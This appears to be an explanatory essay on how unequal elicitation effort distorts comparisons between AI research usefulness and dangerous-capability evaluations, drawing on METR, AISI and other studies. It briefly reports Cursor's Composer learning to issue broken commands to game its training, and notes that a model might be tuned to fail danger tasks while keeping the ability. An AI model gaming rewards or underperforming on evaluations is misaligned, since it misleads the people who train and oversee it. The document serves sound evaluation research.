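# Unequal elicitation effort in AI capability benchmarks and danger evaluations

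## What is being compared, and why effort matters

Elicitation is the work of drawing out what a trained AI model can do, through prompts, tools, software built around the model, larger budgets or a little further training. Elicitation effort is everything that goes into this work: training aimed at the type of task, engineering hours, text budgets, attempts, tools and calendar time. Testers put very different amounts of effort into different tests. One team may give a model good tools and plenty of time to test how well it writes software, while another has a week and a restricted account to test how far the same model could help with a cyberattack. The difference between the two scores then comes partly from the model and partly from the testers' effort.

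The comparison matters in practice because many people who work on AI safety hope to use AI models for research before the models become dangerous, especially for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, uses the term "sweet spot" for the range in which models can greatly improve humanity's ability to handle AI risk but cannot disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. He does not claim that this range exists. Any model able to help that much may also be able to take over, which he calls the "no sweet spot" view. Or the range may be wide, but people may fail to get the useful work out of the models.

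In Carlsmith's definition, the help counts only if someone succeeds in eliciting it, whereas the danger depends on what the models could do at all. So a laboratory that finds a way to get more research out of a model has reason to ask whether it has also raised the model's dangerous abilities, and by how much. Answering that requires measuring both abilities, because Carlsmith's diagrams place capability on a single axis, where usefulness and danger have to move together. A commenter on the essay called the single axis an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model, and Carlsmith had already listed it among the complexities he left out.

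### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the common techniques:

- prompts that encourage a model to plan or to split up a task
- access to a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet
- generating several answers and keeping the best
- placing the model inside a program that guides it through repeated steps
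- having several copies of a model criticise one another's work.

Davidson (2023) used a broader term, "post-training enhancements", which also includes fine-tuning (further training on a small, selected set of data). According to AISI, research has found improvements from such methods comparable to a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle gives a small example. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) had models write out the moves, and the models failed past a certain number of disks. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes how their answers also tended to become shorter and break off. *Comment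 on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary trial in which the prompt instead asked for a program that prints the solution. Four models, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, handled the 15-disk puzzle with very high accuracy and wrote fewer than 5,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). However, the models only wrote the program, and a computer still has to run it to produce the moves.

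Shojaee and colleagues barred tools because they wanted to study how models reason step by step, and they hold that tools raise a model's scores without improving its reasoning. That is a fair choice for their question, but it is less suited to judging how useful or dangerous a model is, since a person who uses a model, whether for useful or harmful ends, will normally let it use a computer.

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it would reach with more elicitation effort. A score with such a gap is under-elicited. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a claim about a model's capability is really a claim about one testing configuration if it doesn't describe how the testers elicited that capability. Such descriptions are often missing. In their audit, 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning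 mode was on.

The size of the gap depends on how much the developer's training has already improved the model. METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous autonomous abilities, tried to measure the gap on 195 moderately easy tasks with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's training of GPT-4 after pretraining raised the success rate from about 5% to about 30%, roughly the same gain as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the rate to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gringras and Salahshoor cite METR for the claim that differences from elicitation are much larger than differences between model versions, but these figures do not support so strong a claim. The models tested are also now several generations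 old. One of METR's caveats is less dated: dangerous tasks may be further from what a developer has already trained for, and so may leave more room for easy improvement.

### Two kinds of test

A capability benchmark is a test of commercially useful skill, here mainly coding and AI research. A danger evaluation is a test of a capability that could cause serious harm, such as cyberattack or help with biological weapons. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview, METR's founder says a benchmark is usually just a dataset. She says METR instead starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause which harm and how, and works backwards to a protocol for running the test properly. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for danger evaluations, also argues that nobody can define a dangerous capability without a threat model. It criticizes existing danger evaluations because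 they often cover a single capability or produce separate measurements that do not combine into one profile. Both problems make danger evaluations harder to compare with benchmarks.

METR's (2024) guidelines show how much work such a protocol can require. Testers first improve the model's performance on practice tasks, then run it on a separate test set. They classify failures as "spurious", "real" or "tradeoffs". A spurious failure has an easy fix and reveals little about the model's ability, as when a bug cuts off the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. In a tradeoff, a fix for one kind of task may hurt performance on another. For example, a model that checks every step carefully may run out of budget before it finishes. Testers must correct spurious failures even in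 the final test, and may do so by counting the run as a success. By contrast, ordinary benchmarks usually count a refusal as a wrong answer.

METR gives three reasons for the extra work. Someone who steals a model, or works at the laboratory that made it, could modify it to bring out more of its ability. Users of a widely available model will try many approaches, and some will find better ones than the testers did. And a developer might have adjusted the model so that it fails the evaluation's particular tasks while keeping most of the ability they test. METR called the guidelines informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation by them, but its reasons explain why a danger evaluation and a benchmark can reasonably require different effort. The evaluation aims to measure what a determined person could get from the model, while the benchmark often aims to measure what a customer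 gets, so the two scores may not be comparable even if each serves its own purpose well.

A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it act in steps, use tools and manage its memory. With the same model, two open-source scaffolds that METR tried did noticeably worse than METR's own simple one. The token budget is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model may read and write in one attempt at a task. METR allowed 500,000 tokens in the experiment with GPT-4. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, allowed between 5 million and 30 million on tests of software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge.

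An effort curve plots the score against the effort allowed, usually measured in tokens. The curve reaches a plateau when more effort of the same kind adds almost nothing. A plateau can mark the limit of the model, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a time limit or a cap on turns can also produce one.

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, commonly 50% or 80%. It is useful here because software tasks and hacking tasks can both be measured in hours of human work. METR's 2024 example protocol also has a "horizon" score, but that score adds up success rates across difficulty levels and converts the sum into hours, so its values are not directly comparable with the 50% horizons used today.

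### Three versions of proportionality

Proportionality is the claim that research usefulness and dangerous capability rise together at a fixed rate. People can mean at least three things by it, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

The levels version of the claim is that, at a given time, models that are strong at research are equally strong at dangerous tasks. Testing it requires scores for both abilities, on a common scale, from a range of models. The growth version is that both abilities rise at the same rate from one release to the next. The gains version is that a single elicitation technique, such as a larger token budget, improves both abilities equally in a single model.

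A hypothetical example shows how one of these claims can hold while the others fail. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 8 hours on research tasks and 2 hours on cyberattack tasks. The claim about levels fails because the horizons differ. A year later, its successor reaches 32 hours and 8 hours. Both horizons have quadrupled, so the claim about growth holds. Then somebody builds a better scaffold for the successor, which raises the horizons to 40 hours and 16 hours. The research horizon has increased by 25% and the cyberattack horizon has doubled, so the claim about gains fails, but the claim about growth still holds for the two releases under the old scaffold.

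Which version matters depends on the decision. The version about gains matters to a laboratory deciding whether it can safely elicit more from today's model for alignment research. The version about growth is more relevant to a plan for the next few releases. McFadyen and colleagues found that the value of larger token budgets varied between benchmarks, which gives some reason to doubt the simplest form of the version about gains.

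### AI research on both sides

The ability to do AI research belongs on both sides of the comparison. Developers sell help with coding and research as a product, and Carlsmith regards automated alignment research as the most important way to use AI for safety. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists AI research and development among the potentially dangerous capabilities that evaluators need to test, along with cyberattack, weapons knowledge and deception.

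Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets a threshold for automated AI research in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The threshold is met in either of two cases. In the first, the company's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. In the second, AI progress runs at twice its expected rate and twice the fastest sustained rate seen without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Anthropic's stated worry is that automated AI research could make the other dangers in the policy develop very quickly.

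That is a high bar, and a model can be a very useful research assistant while well below it. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling out that it had was increasingly difficult and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like.

A high score on METR's early danger evaluation is likewise good news for a customer and a warning for a risk assessor. The example tasks in METR's protocol include replicating machine-learning papers as well as building a phishing site, and METR describes the task suite in its overview of the materials as measuring something like the ability to do engineering and research autonomously at a professional level.

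Anyone comparing usefulness with danger therefore has to decide whether AI research counts as usefulness, danger or both. If the same research score enters both measures, they will rise together whatever the models are like, because part of each is the same number. If AI research counts only as usefulness, "danger" means cyberattack, biological weapons and the like, and a finding that danger lags behind usefulness gives no reassurance about automated AI research. If it counts only as danger, usefulness has to be measured on other work, and ordinary software engineering requires many of the same skills as AI research.

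### Effort as a confound

Effort is a confound here, meaning a third factor whose effect on the measurements people can mistake for the relation they are studying. Suppose that a model, with as much help as possible, would solve 60% of a set of coding tasks and 60% of a set of hacking tasks. A team with a month and good tools measures 58% on coding. A team with a week, working with a version of the model that often refuses, measures 25% on hacking. The model is equally good at both, but these scores make it look more than twice as good at coding. Unequal effort can also hide a real difference. If the hacking team works harder, a model that is much weaker at hacking can appear equally good at both.

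There are good reasons to expect too little elicitation effort in danger evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Developers can fall short too. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some evaluations under its Responsible Scaling Policy had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low.

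But danger evaluations can also receive more effort than benchmarks. Some evaluators test "helpful-only" models, which have not been trained to refuse, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions this among several ways to avoid underestimating a model. Correcting failures by hand, as METR's guidelines require, raises the danger score relative to an uncorrected benchmark score, and METR notes that its method may overestimate a model if testers wrongly treat real failures as spurious. In the AISI study by McFadyen and colleagues, the danger evaluations had larger budgets, with 50 million tokens per attempt on a set of short hacking challenges and 100 million on a long simulated attack, compared with at most 30 million on the other five benchmarks.

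Too little effort on danger evaluations makes models look safer, relative to their usefulness, than they are, so the sweet spot in which people can use them safely looks wider than it is. Too little effort on research tasks makes the sweet spot look narrower, which could lead a laboratory to give up useful work for no gain in safety. To tell which error is present, readers have to look at the budgets, tools, access and preparation behind each pair of scores, not just the names of the tests.

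## How unequal effort distorts a comparison

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a claim about a model's capability is an inference from its benchmark score, and that it depends on assumptions about what capability is and what else affects the score. People often read the score as a direct measurement instead. In the simplest theory, which comes from psychological testing, the observed score equals a true score plus random error. If the errors average out to zero and are unrelated to ability, the average over many questions gives the true score. Almost everyone who reports an average relies on this theory, usually without stating it.

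Jo and Wilson think the theory fits AI models badly. They add terms to the equation for question wording, settings such as the randomness of the model's answers, and context such as the instructions before the question. Like elicitation effort, these factors shift scores systematically, so asking more questions doesn't average out their effects, and they confound a comparison if they differ between two tests.

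Jo and Wilson estimated the abilities of seven open-source models on eight tasks by four methods to show that the choice of theory matters. One model was equally accurate on two of the tasks, but a method that accounts for question difficulty gave it a lower ability on the task with easier questions. The experiment varied the wording of questions and kept the inference strategy fixed, so it does not estimate the effect of effort. Jo and Wilson also consider the objection that benchmarks are engineering tools, for which a plain average is good enough if it helps developers work quickly. They accept that use, but say the hidden assumptions cause trouble when people use the scores for other purposes. Comparing research ability with dangerous ability is usually one of those purposes.

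### A simple model of effort

For time horizons, a simple model with an effort term is:

log H(d) = a(d) + b(d) × log E(d)

Here d is the domain, either research (R) or danger (D), H is the measured time horizon, a represents the model's ability, and E is the effort. The effort elasticity, b, is the percentage change in the horizon for a one percent change in effort. Quadrupling the effort doubles the horizon if b is 0.5 and leaves it unchanged if b is 0.

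The equation holds only up to the plateau. A test that stops before the plateau understates the model's horizon. For example, if b is 0.5, the test understates the horizon by a factor of 2 when the model needs four times the tester's budget to reach its plateau, and by a factor of 3 when it needs nine times the budget.

Real effort curves are less regular than the equation. A model may solve nothing until the budget passes some minimum, and the same number of tokens can produce different scores depending on whether the model uses them for one long attempt or several short ones. A model may also stop long before it uses up its budget. The equation is still enough to show which comparisons unequal effort can distort.

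### When the effort terms cancel

Subtracting the equation for danger from the equation for research gives:

log H(R) − log H(D) = [a(R) − a(D)] + [b(R) × log E(R) − b(D) × log E(D)]

The first bracket is the difference in ability, and the second is the distortion from effort. The second bracket disappears if both domains have the same elasticity and received the same effort. It can also disappear by coincidence, if greater effort in one domain offsets a smaller elasticity there. If both elasticities are 0.5 but the research test received 16 times as much effort as the danger test, a model that is equally good at both will appear to have a research horizon four times as long as its danger horizon.

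Even when both tests use the same token budget, the comparison can depend on the size of that budget. For example, a model might have a one-hour horizon in both research and danger at 1 million tokens per attempt, with an elasticity of 0.25 in research and 0.5 in danger. With 16 million tokens, its research horizon is 2 hours and its danger horizon is 4 hours. A tester who used the smaller budget would call the two abilities equal, while one who used the larger budget would say the model was twice as good at the dangerous tasks. Both would be right about their own budget, so a claim comparing the two abilities has to state the effort it assumes. The comparison stops depending on the budget once both tests reach their plateaus, because the measured horizons are then the horizons at ample effort, even if one test needed far more tokens to get there.

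Growth is easier to compare than levels. If a team gives the old and new models the same effort, and the elasticity stays the same, the effort term cancels out of the growth rate. A danger test that always receives a sixteenth of the research test's effort will therefore measure growth correctly, although its level will be wrong every year. The two domains can have different elasticities, as long as neither changes.

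However, elasticities can differ between models. McFadyen and colleagues measured how many percentage points each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens, once it had begun to solve tasks. On short hacking challenges, newer models almost always gained more, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between release date and gain (1 would be a perfect ordering). On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, the correlation was only 0.20. These gains are in percentage points of tasks solved, so they are not elasticities of a time horizon, and the software result comes from six models. But they are a reason to doubt that the effort terms cancel in a fixed-budget comparison of growth in hacking and software engineering.

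Effort also includes much more than tokens, and several small shortfalls can add up to a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine aspects of elicitation. If each preserves 95% of a model's ability, the whole test preserves 63%, and at 90% each it preserves only 39%. Two teams with this five-point difference on each aspect would get results for the same model that differ by a factor of 1.6. The calculation assumes the nine aspects are independent, but Gringras and Salahshoor note that in practice the aspects interact and can make up for one another. Some of the published comparisons behind their example also change the model along with the technique. The example therefore doesn't show how large the total shortfall usually is.

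### Two invented cases

In both of the following cases, only the danger test has a problem. The research test uses enough effort to measure the true horizons, which are 4 hours for the old model and 8 hours for the new one.

| | Old model | New model | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, true and measured (both cases) | 4 hours | 8 hours | 2× |
| Case 1: danger, true | 4 hours | 12 hours | 3× |
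| Case 1: danger, measured | 2 hours | 4 hours | 2× |
| Case 2: danger, true | 4 hours | 8 hours | 2× |
| Case 2: danger, measured | 2 hours | 8 hours | 4× |

In case 1, danger grows faster than research, but the danger test has a tight budget that cuts the old model's measured horizon by a factor of 2 and the new model's by a factor of 3. Both measured horizons therefore double, and the two abilities appear to grow at the same rate. The new model's danger horizon also appears to be half its research horizon, when it is actually one and a half times as long. A laboratory that used these numbers to plan its next release would expect the two abilities to keep pace with each other. If the true trends continued for one more release, the research horizon would be 16 hours and the danger horizon 36 hours.

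A fixed token budget can plausibly understate a newer model's ability more than an older one's. Longer tasks need more tokens, and AISI points out that a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first, while shorter ones still get a full attempt. A more capable model has more of its ability in those long tasks, so the budget hides more of what it can do. AISI's example is The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also reports that progress looks faster with larger budgets, as one would expect if small budgets hold back newer models most.

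In case 2, the true research and danger horizons both double, but the danger test halves the old model's horizon and measures the new model's in full. The measured danger horizon therefore rises from 2 to 8 hours, and danger appears to have quadrupled when it actually grew in proportion to research. This could easily happen if the testers improved between the two releases, for example by getting a larger budget, a better scaffold or a version of the model that does not refuse. Part of the measured jump would then come from better testing rather than a more capable model.

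Case 2 can also occur when the testers change nothing. Newer models often need fewer tokens for the same task, so the same budget may be too small for an old model but large enough for a new one. McFadyen and colleagues fitted a trend to token use on 27 hacking challenges that all ten of their models could solve. The trend implies that the newest model needed about 60% fewer output tokens than the oldest. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its set of narrow hacking tasks with only 2.5 million tokens per attempt. For those two models, the length of the tasks limited the measurement more than the budget did.

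So a fixed budget can distort growth in either direction. Newer models attempt longer tasks, which makes the cut larger, but they also use tokens more efficiently, which makes it smaller. The measured growth equals the true growth multiplied by the old cut and divided by the new cut. In case 1 that gives 3 × 2 ÷ 3 = 2, and in case 2 it gives 2 × 2 ÷ 1 = 4. If both models lose the same proportion of their horizon, the measured growth is correct however large the cut is. The research test can have cuts of its own. Someone who knows only that the danger test was under-elicited cannot tell whether it understated or overstated the growth in danger.

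### The starting-point effect

The gains version of proportionality can also mislead because a single technique can add little in a domain where people have worked for years and a lot in one where they have hardly started. The gains then differ even if the model is equally good at both domains and responds equally well to effort.

In the equation, the gain in horizon depends on the ratio of total effort after the addition to total effort before it, not on the amount added. Suppose that both domains have an elasticity of 0.5, and that research has already received ten units of effort and danger one. A new technique adds one unit to each. Research effort goes from 10 to 11, which raises its horizon by about 5%, while danger effort goes from 1 to 2, which raises its horizon by about 41%. This difference comes entirely from the earlier effort, and swapping the earlier amounts would reverse it,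 but an observer could easily conclude that the technique mainly helps with dangerous tasks. The distortion is even stronger when one domain has reached its plateau, because the technique then adds nothing there.

The imbalance is also temporary. Once testers have put ten units into the danger domain, the next unit adds 5% there too. A single before-and-after measurement is therefore weak evidence of what later techniques will do.

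Whether the 41% counts as new danger depends on who could already have achieved it. If nobody outside the laboratory could have invented the technique, then the laboratory has increased what the model can do in practice and should take the larger gain seriously. If a competent attacker would have found the same improvement within a week, the danger already existed and the earlier test missed it. Either way, the gap between 5% and 41% does not show how closely the two abilities are linked inside the model.

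Some results from McFadyen and colleagues fit this pattern. They compared scores at the budgets testers typically use with scores at much larger ones. On TerminalBench, a test of work in a computer's command line, typical budgets already reach about 7.3 million tokens, and going up to 10 million added 1.3 percentage points on average. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the typical budget is 1 million tokens, and going up to 10 million added 11.7 points. But the FrontierMath budget grew tenfold, while the TerminalBench budget grew by less than half. If TerminalBench scores kept rising at the same rate for each proportional increase in budget, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, not far from the FrontierMath gain. Much of the difference between the benchmarks may therefore come from the starting budgets rather than the kind of task, though both estimates are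 uncertain and the FrontierMath set had only twelve problems.

A low starting budget leaves room for a large gain only if the kind of effort testers add helps with the task. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, has a typical budget of only 16,000 tokens, yet raising it to 10 million added just 0.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that how much extra tokens help depends on whether a task lets the model search, revise its work or check its answers.

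### Why correlation does not settle proportionality

One might try to avoid these problems by testing many models and checking whether the generally more capable ones are also more dangerous. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did something similar in *Safetywashing*. They worried that developers could present ordinary capability improvements as safety progress, so they measured how strongly scores on various safety benchmarks correlate with general capability.

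Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, put each benchmark's scores on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the models, and its value for each model became that model's capabilities score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark. This correlation depends only on the order of the models. It is 100% if the order is the same on both measures and −100% if it is reversed.

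For danger, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which tests hazardous knowledge, and inverted the results so that a higher score meant a safer model. The correlations with general capability were −87.5% for biosecurity, −81.1% for chemical security and −86.0% for cybersecurity, so more capable models strongly tended to have more knowledge that could be misused. These correlations are about as strong as those of the capability benchmarks themselves, which ranged from 61.5% to 89.7%.

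This is good evidence that hazardous knowledge rises with general capability, at least among the models of that time. It doesn't show how fast hazardous knowledge rises, so it doesn't establish that the two are proportional. Suppose four models have research horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Their danger horizons could be 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, or 1, 4, 16 and 64 hours, or 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 hours. The rank correlation is 100% in all three cases, but as the research horizon grows eightfold, the danger horizon grows eightfold in the first, 64-fold in the second and by 30% in the third.

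The more common Pearson correlation, which uses the values themselves rather than their order, has the same limitation. The slope of a fitted straight line equals the correlation times the spread of the danger scores, divided by the spread of the capability scores. So two datasets with a correlation of 0.9 can have very different slopes.

Ren and colleagues treat correlation and slope separately, and they say that a safety benchmark is open to misuse when both are high. On MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text-based games, the correlation with capability was −49.9%, yet scores hardly changed from one model to another. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, they report a slope of 30.8 for models without chat training and 38.2 for chat models. Even a slope like this would not answer the question for time horizons, because a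 percentage of correct answers cannot exceed 100 and does not convert into hours of work at a fixed rate.

Correlation is also a poor way to detect unequal effort. If a tight budget halved every model's danger horizon, the order of the models would stay the same, and so would the rank correlation. In both invented cases above, the new model ranks higher than the old one on research and on danger, in both the true and the measured figures. The rank correlation would therefore be perfect, even though the measured growth in danger is wrong in both cases.

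The strong correlations may not extend to other danger evaluations either. Ren and colleagues also used CybersecEval2, a collection of cybersecurity tests, and found that correlations among chat models varied much more, with −85.8% on one part, −50.3% on another and +40.4% on a third. The third part measures how often a model responds safely, so it probably depends on refusal training as well as ability. The study's models also ranged from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters, and such a wide range tends to produce higher correlations than a comparison among a few leading models would.

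*One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single component accounts for 79.4% of the variation in benchmark scores among frontier models, so the general factor that Ren and colleagues relied on also appears in newer models. But this kind of analysis uses correlations, which remove each benchmark's original scale. The single component would account for just as much of the variation even if danger rose twice as fast as research usefulness in every model.

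## Training and product investment before the test

Much of the effort behind a score comes before any evaluator sees the model. A company that sells a coding assistant has trained the model on coding problems, watched customers use it and trained it again on what went wrong. That work helps the model when it is tested on software tasks, but it helps on cyberattack or biology tasks only as far as the training carries over.

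### How commercial training raises a score

Reinforcement learning is an important part of this training. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the developer adjusts the model so that successful approaches become more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and the start-ups that supply them for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe a typical coding task. The model receives a software project with a bug and some failing tests, then edits the code, and the grader runs the tests. Nobody has to read the answer, so the developer can repeat the process on a very large scale.

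The method compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always solves or always fails. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. As the model improves, it starts to solve tasks it used to fail every time, and the developer may drop tasks it solves about 70% of the time. A developer therefore needs many tasks, from easy to very hard, each with a grader that the model cannot cheat. Mathematics and coding came first and still have the most tasks, but the number of office tasks, such as filing expense reports, is growing quickly. If nobody has built graded tasks for a skill, the model improves at it only through what it learns from other training.

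Developers can also train models on data from product use. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, trains its Composer models on customers' reactions, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, checks it against its own tests and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a trial on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

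Those gains are small, but Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day, and the cycle also reveals failures. Composer once learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, because the training process discarded those attempts instead of penalising them. Cursor noticed and corrected this. An outside evaluator with a week of access has no comparable source of failures to learn from.

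In May 2026, Cursor announced Composer 2.5, which it built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the same open model it used for Composer 2. Cursor attributes the improvement over Composer 2 to more training, harder tasks and new learning methods. Comparing Composer 2.5's coding score with a danger evaluation of Kimi K2.5 would be a mistake, because only the coding score would reflect Cursor's training. The different names make this mistake easy to spot, but it is much harder to spot when one developer does all the training before release, because outsiders can't see how much of it went into each skill.

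### Spending on products and on danger testing

Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year. Their interviewees said a single task is usually priced at $200 to $2,000, and one supplier estimates that the computing power to train on it costs the developer about $2,400 more. Developers have a clear commercial reason to spend this much on coding. In early 2026, when Anthropic raised $30 billion, Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1* put the company's annual revenue run rate at $14 billion.

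For danger testing, the clearest public figures come from governments. Britain's AISI says it receives £66 million per financial year and has more than 100 technical staff. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, from May 2026, calls it one of the world's largest and best-funded government efforts of its kind. Its American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The congressman behind a bill to establish the centre in law thinks it needs closer to $100 million a year. In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

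It is reasonable to conclude from these figures that far more money goes into making models useful than into testing them for danger, but they do not give a ratio of the effort behind coding scores to the effort behind cyber or biology scores. The $1 billion was a sum under discussion for tasks of every kind, and AISI's budget also pays for research on safeguards, alignment and societal resilience. The sources do not report how much Anthropic, OpenAI or Google spend on testing their own models for danger or how many people they assign to it, and they do not separate spending on coding from other training.

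Some people argue that developers, because of their incentives, put more effort into eliciting coding skill than almost any other skill. A company that earns a lot from a coding assistant will put many engineers to work on its tools, while an experiment in which a model runs a small shop gets only a few. Models also make basic mistakes in such experiments that they rarely make when coding. These mistakes are weak evidence of how large the elicitation gap is, because the other tasks may be harder for the models. For example, operating a website through its buttons and menus is an awkward way for a language model to work.

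Following the same argument, evaluators can roughly bound the gap by assuming that a model could do as well on a neglected kind of task as on the kind it has trained on most. This assumption is often cautious, but it can fail if the neglected task suits the model better, for instance because it depends on knowledge rather than long sequences of actions.

### METR's comparison of developer and evaluator

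In METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4, OpenAI's post-training helped far more than the prompts, tools and action selection that METR added. METR made a serious attempt, which included training a model on 8,947 human ratings to choose between actions. But it had to fine-tune through OpenAI's public service, whose only training method was learning from examples, while OpenAI could change the whole model however it liked. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to raise a model's ability dramatically once the developer has competently trained it to act as an agent.

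The experiment may exaggerate the developer's advantage. METR spent only a day or two writing prompts for the version of GPT-4 without OpenAI's later training, so the starting score of 5% was probably too low. METR also included some groups of tasks only after seeing a GPT-4 Turbo agent solve at least one of them, which may have widened the differences between agents of about that level.

The tasks also test research skill and dangerous capabilities only indirectly. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the weight in the score, cybersecurity 2% and machine learning 1%. The experiment also predates OpenAI's o1, which began the wave of reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics. It is best read as early evidence about general skill at acting as an agent. If hacking depends mostly on that skill, an evaluator already benefits from most of the developer's work. But if hacking needs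 something the developer never trained, METR's result suggests that the evaluator will struggle to make up the difference with prompts and tools.

### Eliciting a skill and teaching one

Missing training may or may not make a danger score wrong, depending on whether the training would have brought out a skill that the model already has or created a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, call the first eliciting and the second teaching. They argue that the distinction matters for safety because someone with few resources may be able to elicit a latent skill, while teaching a new one requires much more information.

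Scores alone cannot separate the two. A model with a latent skill and a model without it can both start at zero, and both can improve with training. Donoway and colleagues therefore measure how much useful information the model absorbs on the way. Their measure starts from the model's loss on an example, which is the number of bits needed to record the right answer given the model's prediction. If the model gives the right answer a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit, and if it gives a quarter, the loss is 2 bits. For n training examples, the excess description length is:

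EDL = (total loss on the training examples, each measured just before the model trains on it) − n × (the final model's average loss on new examples)

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 examples, and both start with a loss of 1 bit and finish at 0.1. The first model's loss drops to 0.1 after five examples, so it has absorbed 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000 examples, averaging 0.45 above the final value, so it has absorbed about 450 bits. Testing before and after training would give the same two results for both models, even though the second absorbed about a hundred times as much information.

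The measure depends on the training method and the order of the examples, and Donoway and colleagues point out that a model may first learn only the format of the answers, which also produces a quick early improvement. Their paper is theoretical, but experiments have found the same general pattern. *Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching, and sometimes only a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, the numbers that make up a model, could close up to 50% of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters closed 95% of it. The tasks in *Bits That Count* range from arithmetic and reading comprehension to multi-step reasoning, so it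 is less certain that hacking or laboratory work would follow the same pattern.

If a handful of examples would unlock a dangerous skill, a low score on the danger evaluation is a serious measurement error. If the skill would take months of training and a large supply of graded tasks, the model lacks it, and the low score is correct. That score may still be a poor guide to the developer's next model, since the developer could decide to do that training. Commercial coding training probably both elicits existing skills and teaches new ones. Outsiders rarely have the training data or earlier versions of the model, so they can't easily tell how much each contributed to a coding score.

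Removing hazardous text from the training data also changes what a model can do. If a model was never trained on the relevant biology, better prompts will not bring it out, and its low score should not be blamed on too little effort in testing. But the change may not last. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of open protein models was effective and selective, but did not necessarily hold up against later fine-tuning. Such fine-tuning teaches the model again and requires the data to do so.

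### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone can download and change. A danger evaluation of the released version would therefore be weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the worst case for the larger model by training it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

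In biology, the extra training substantially raised scores on many tests. The released model scored zero on one set of written questions because it refused to answer, but after the training it did better than the human experts. It remained below expert level at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the removal of refusals and to web browsing, though the model's ability in biology also increased.

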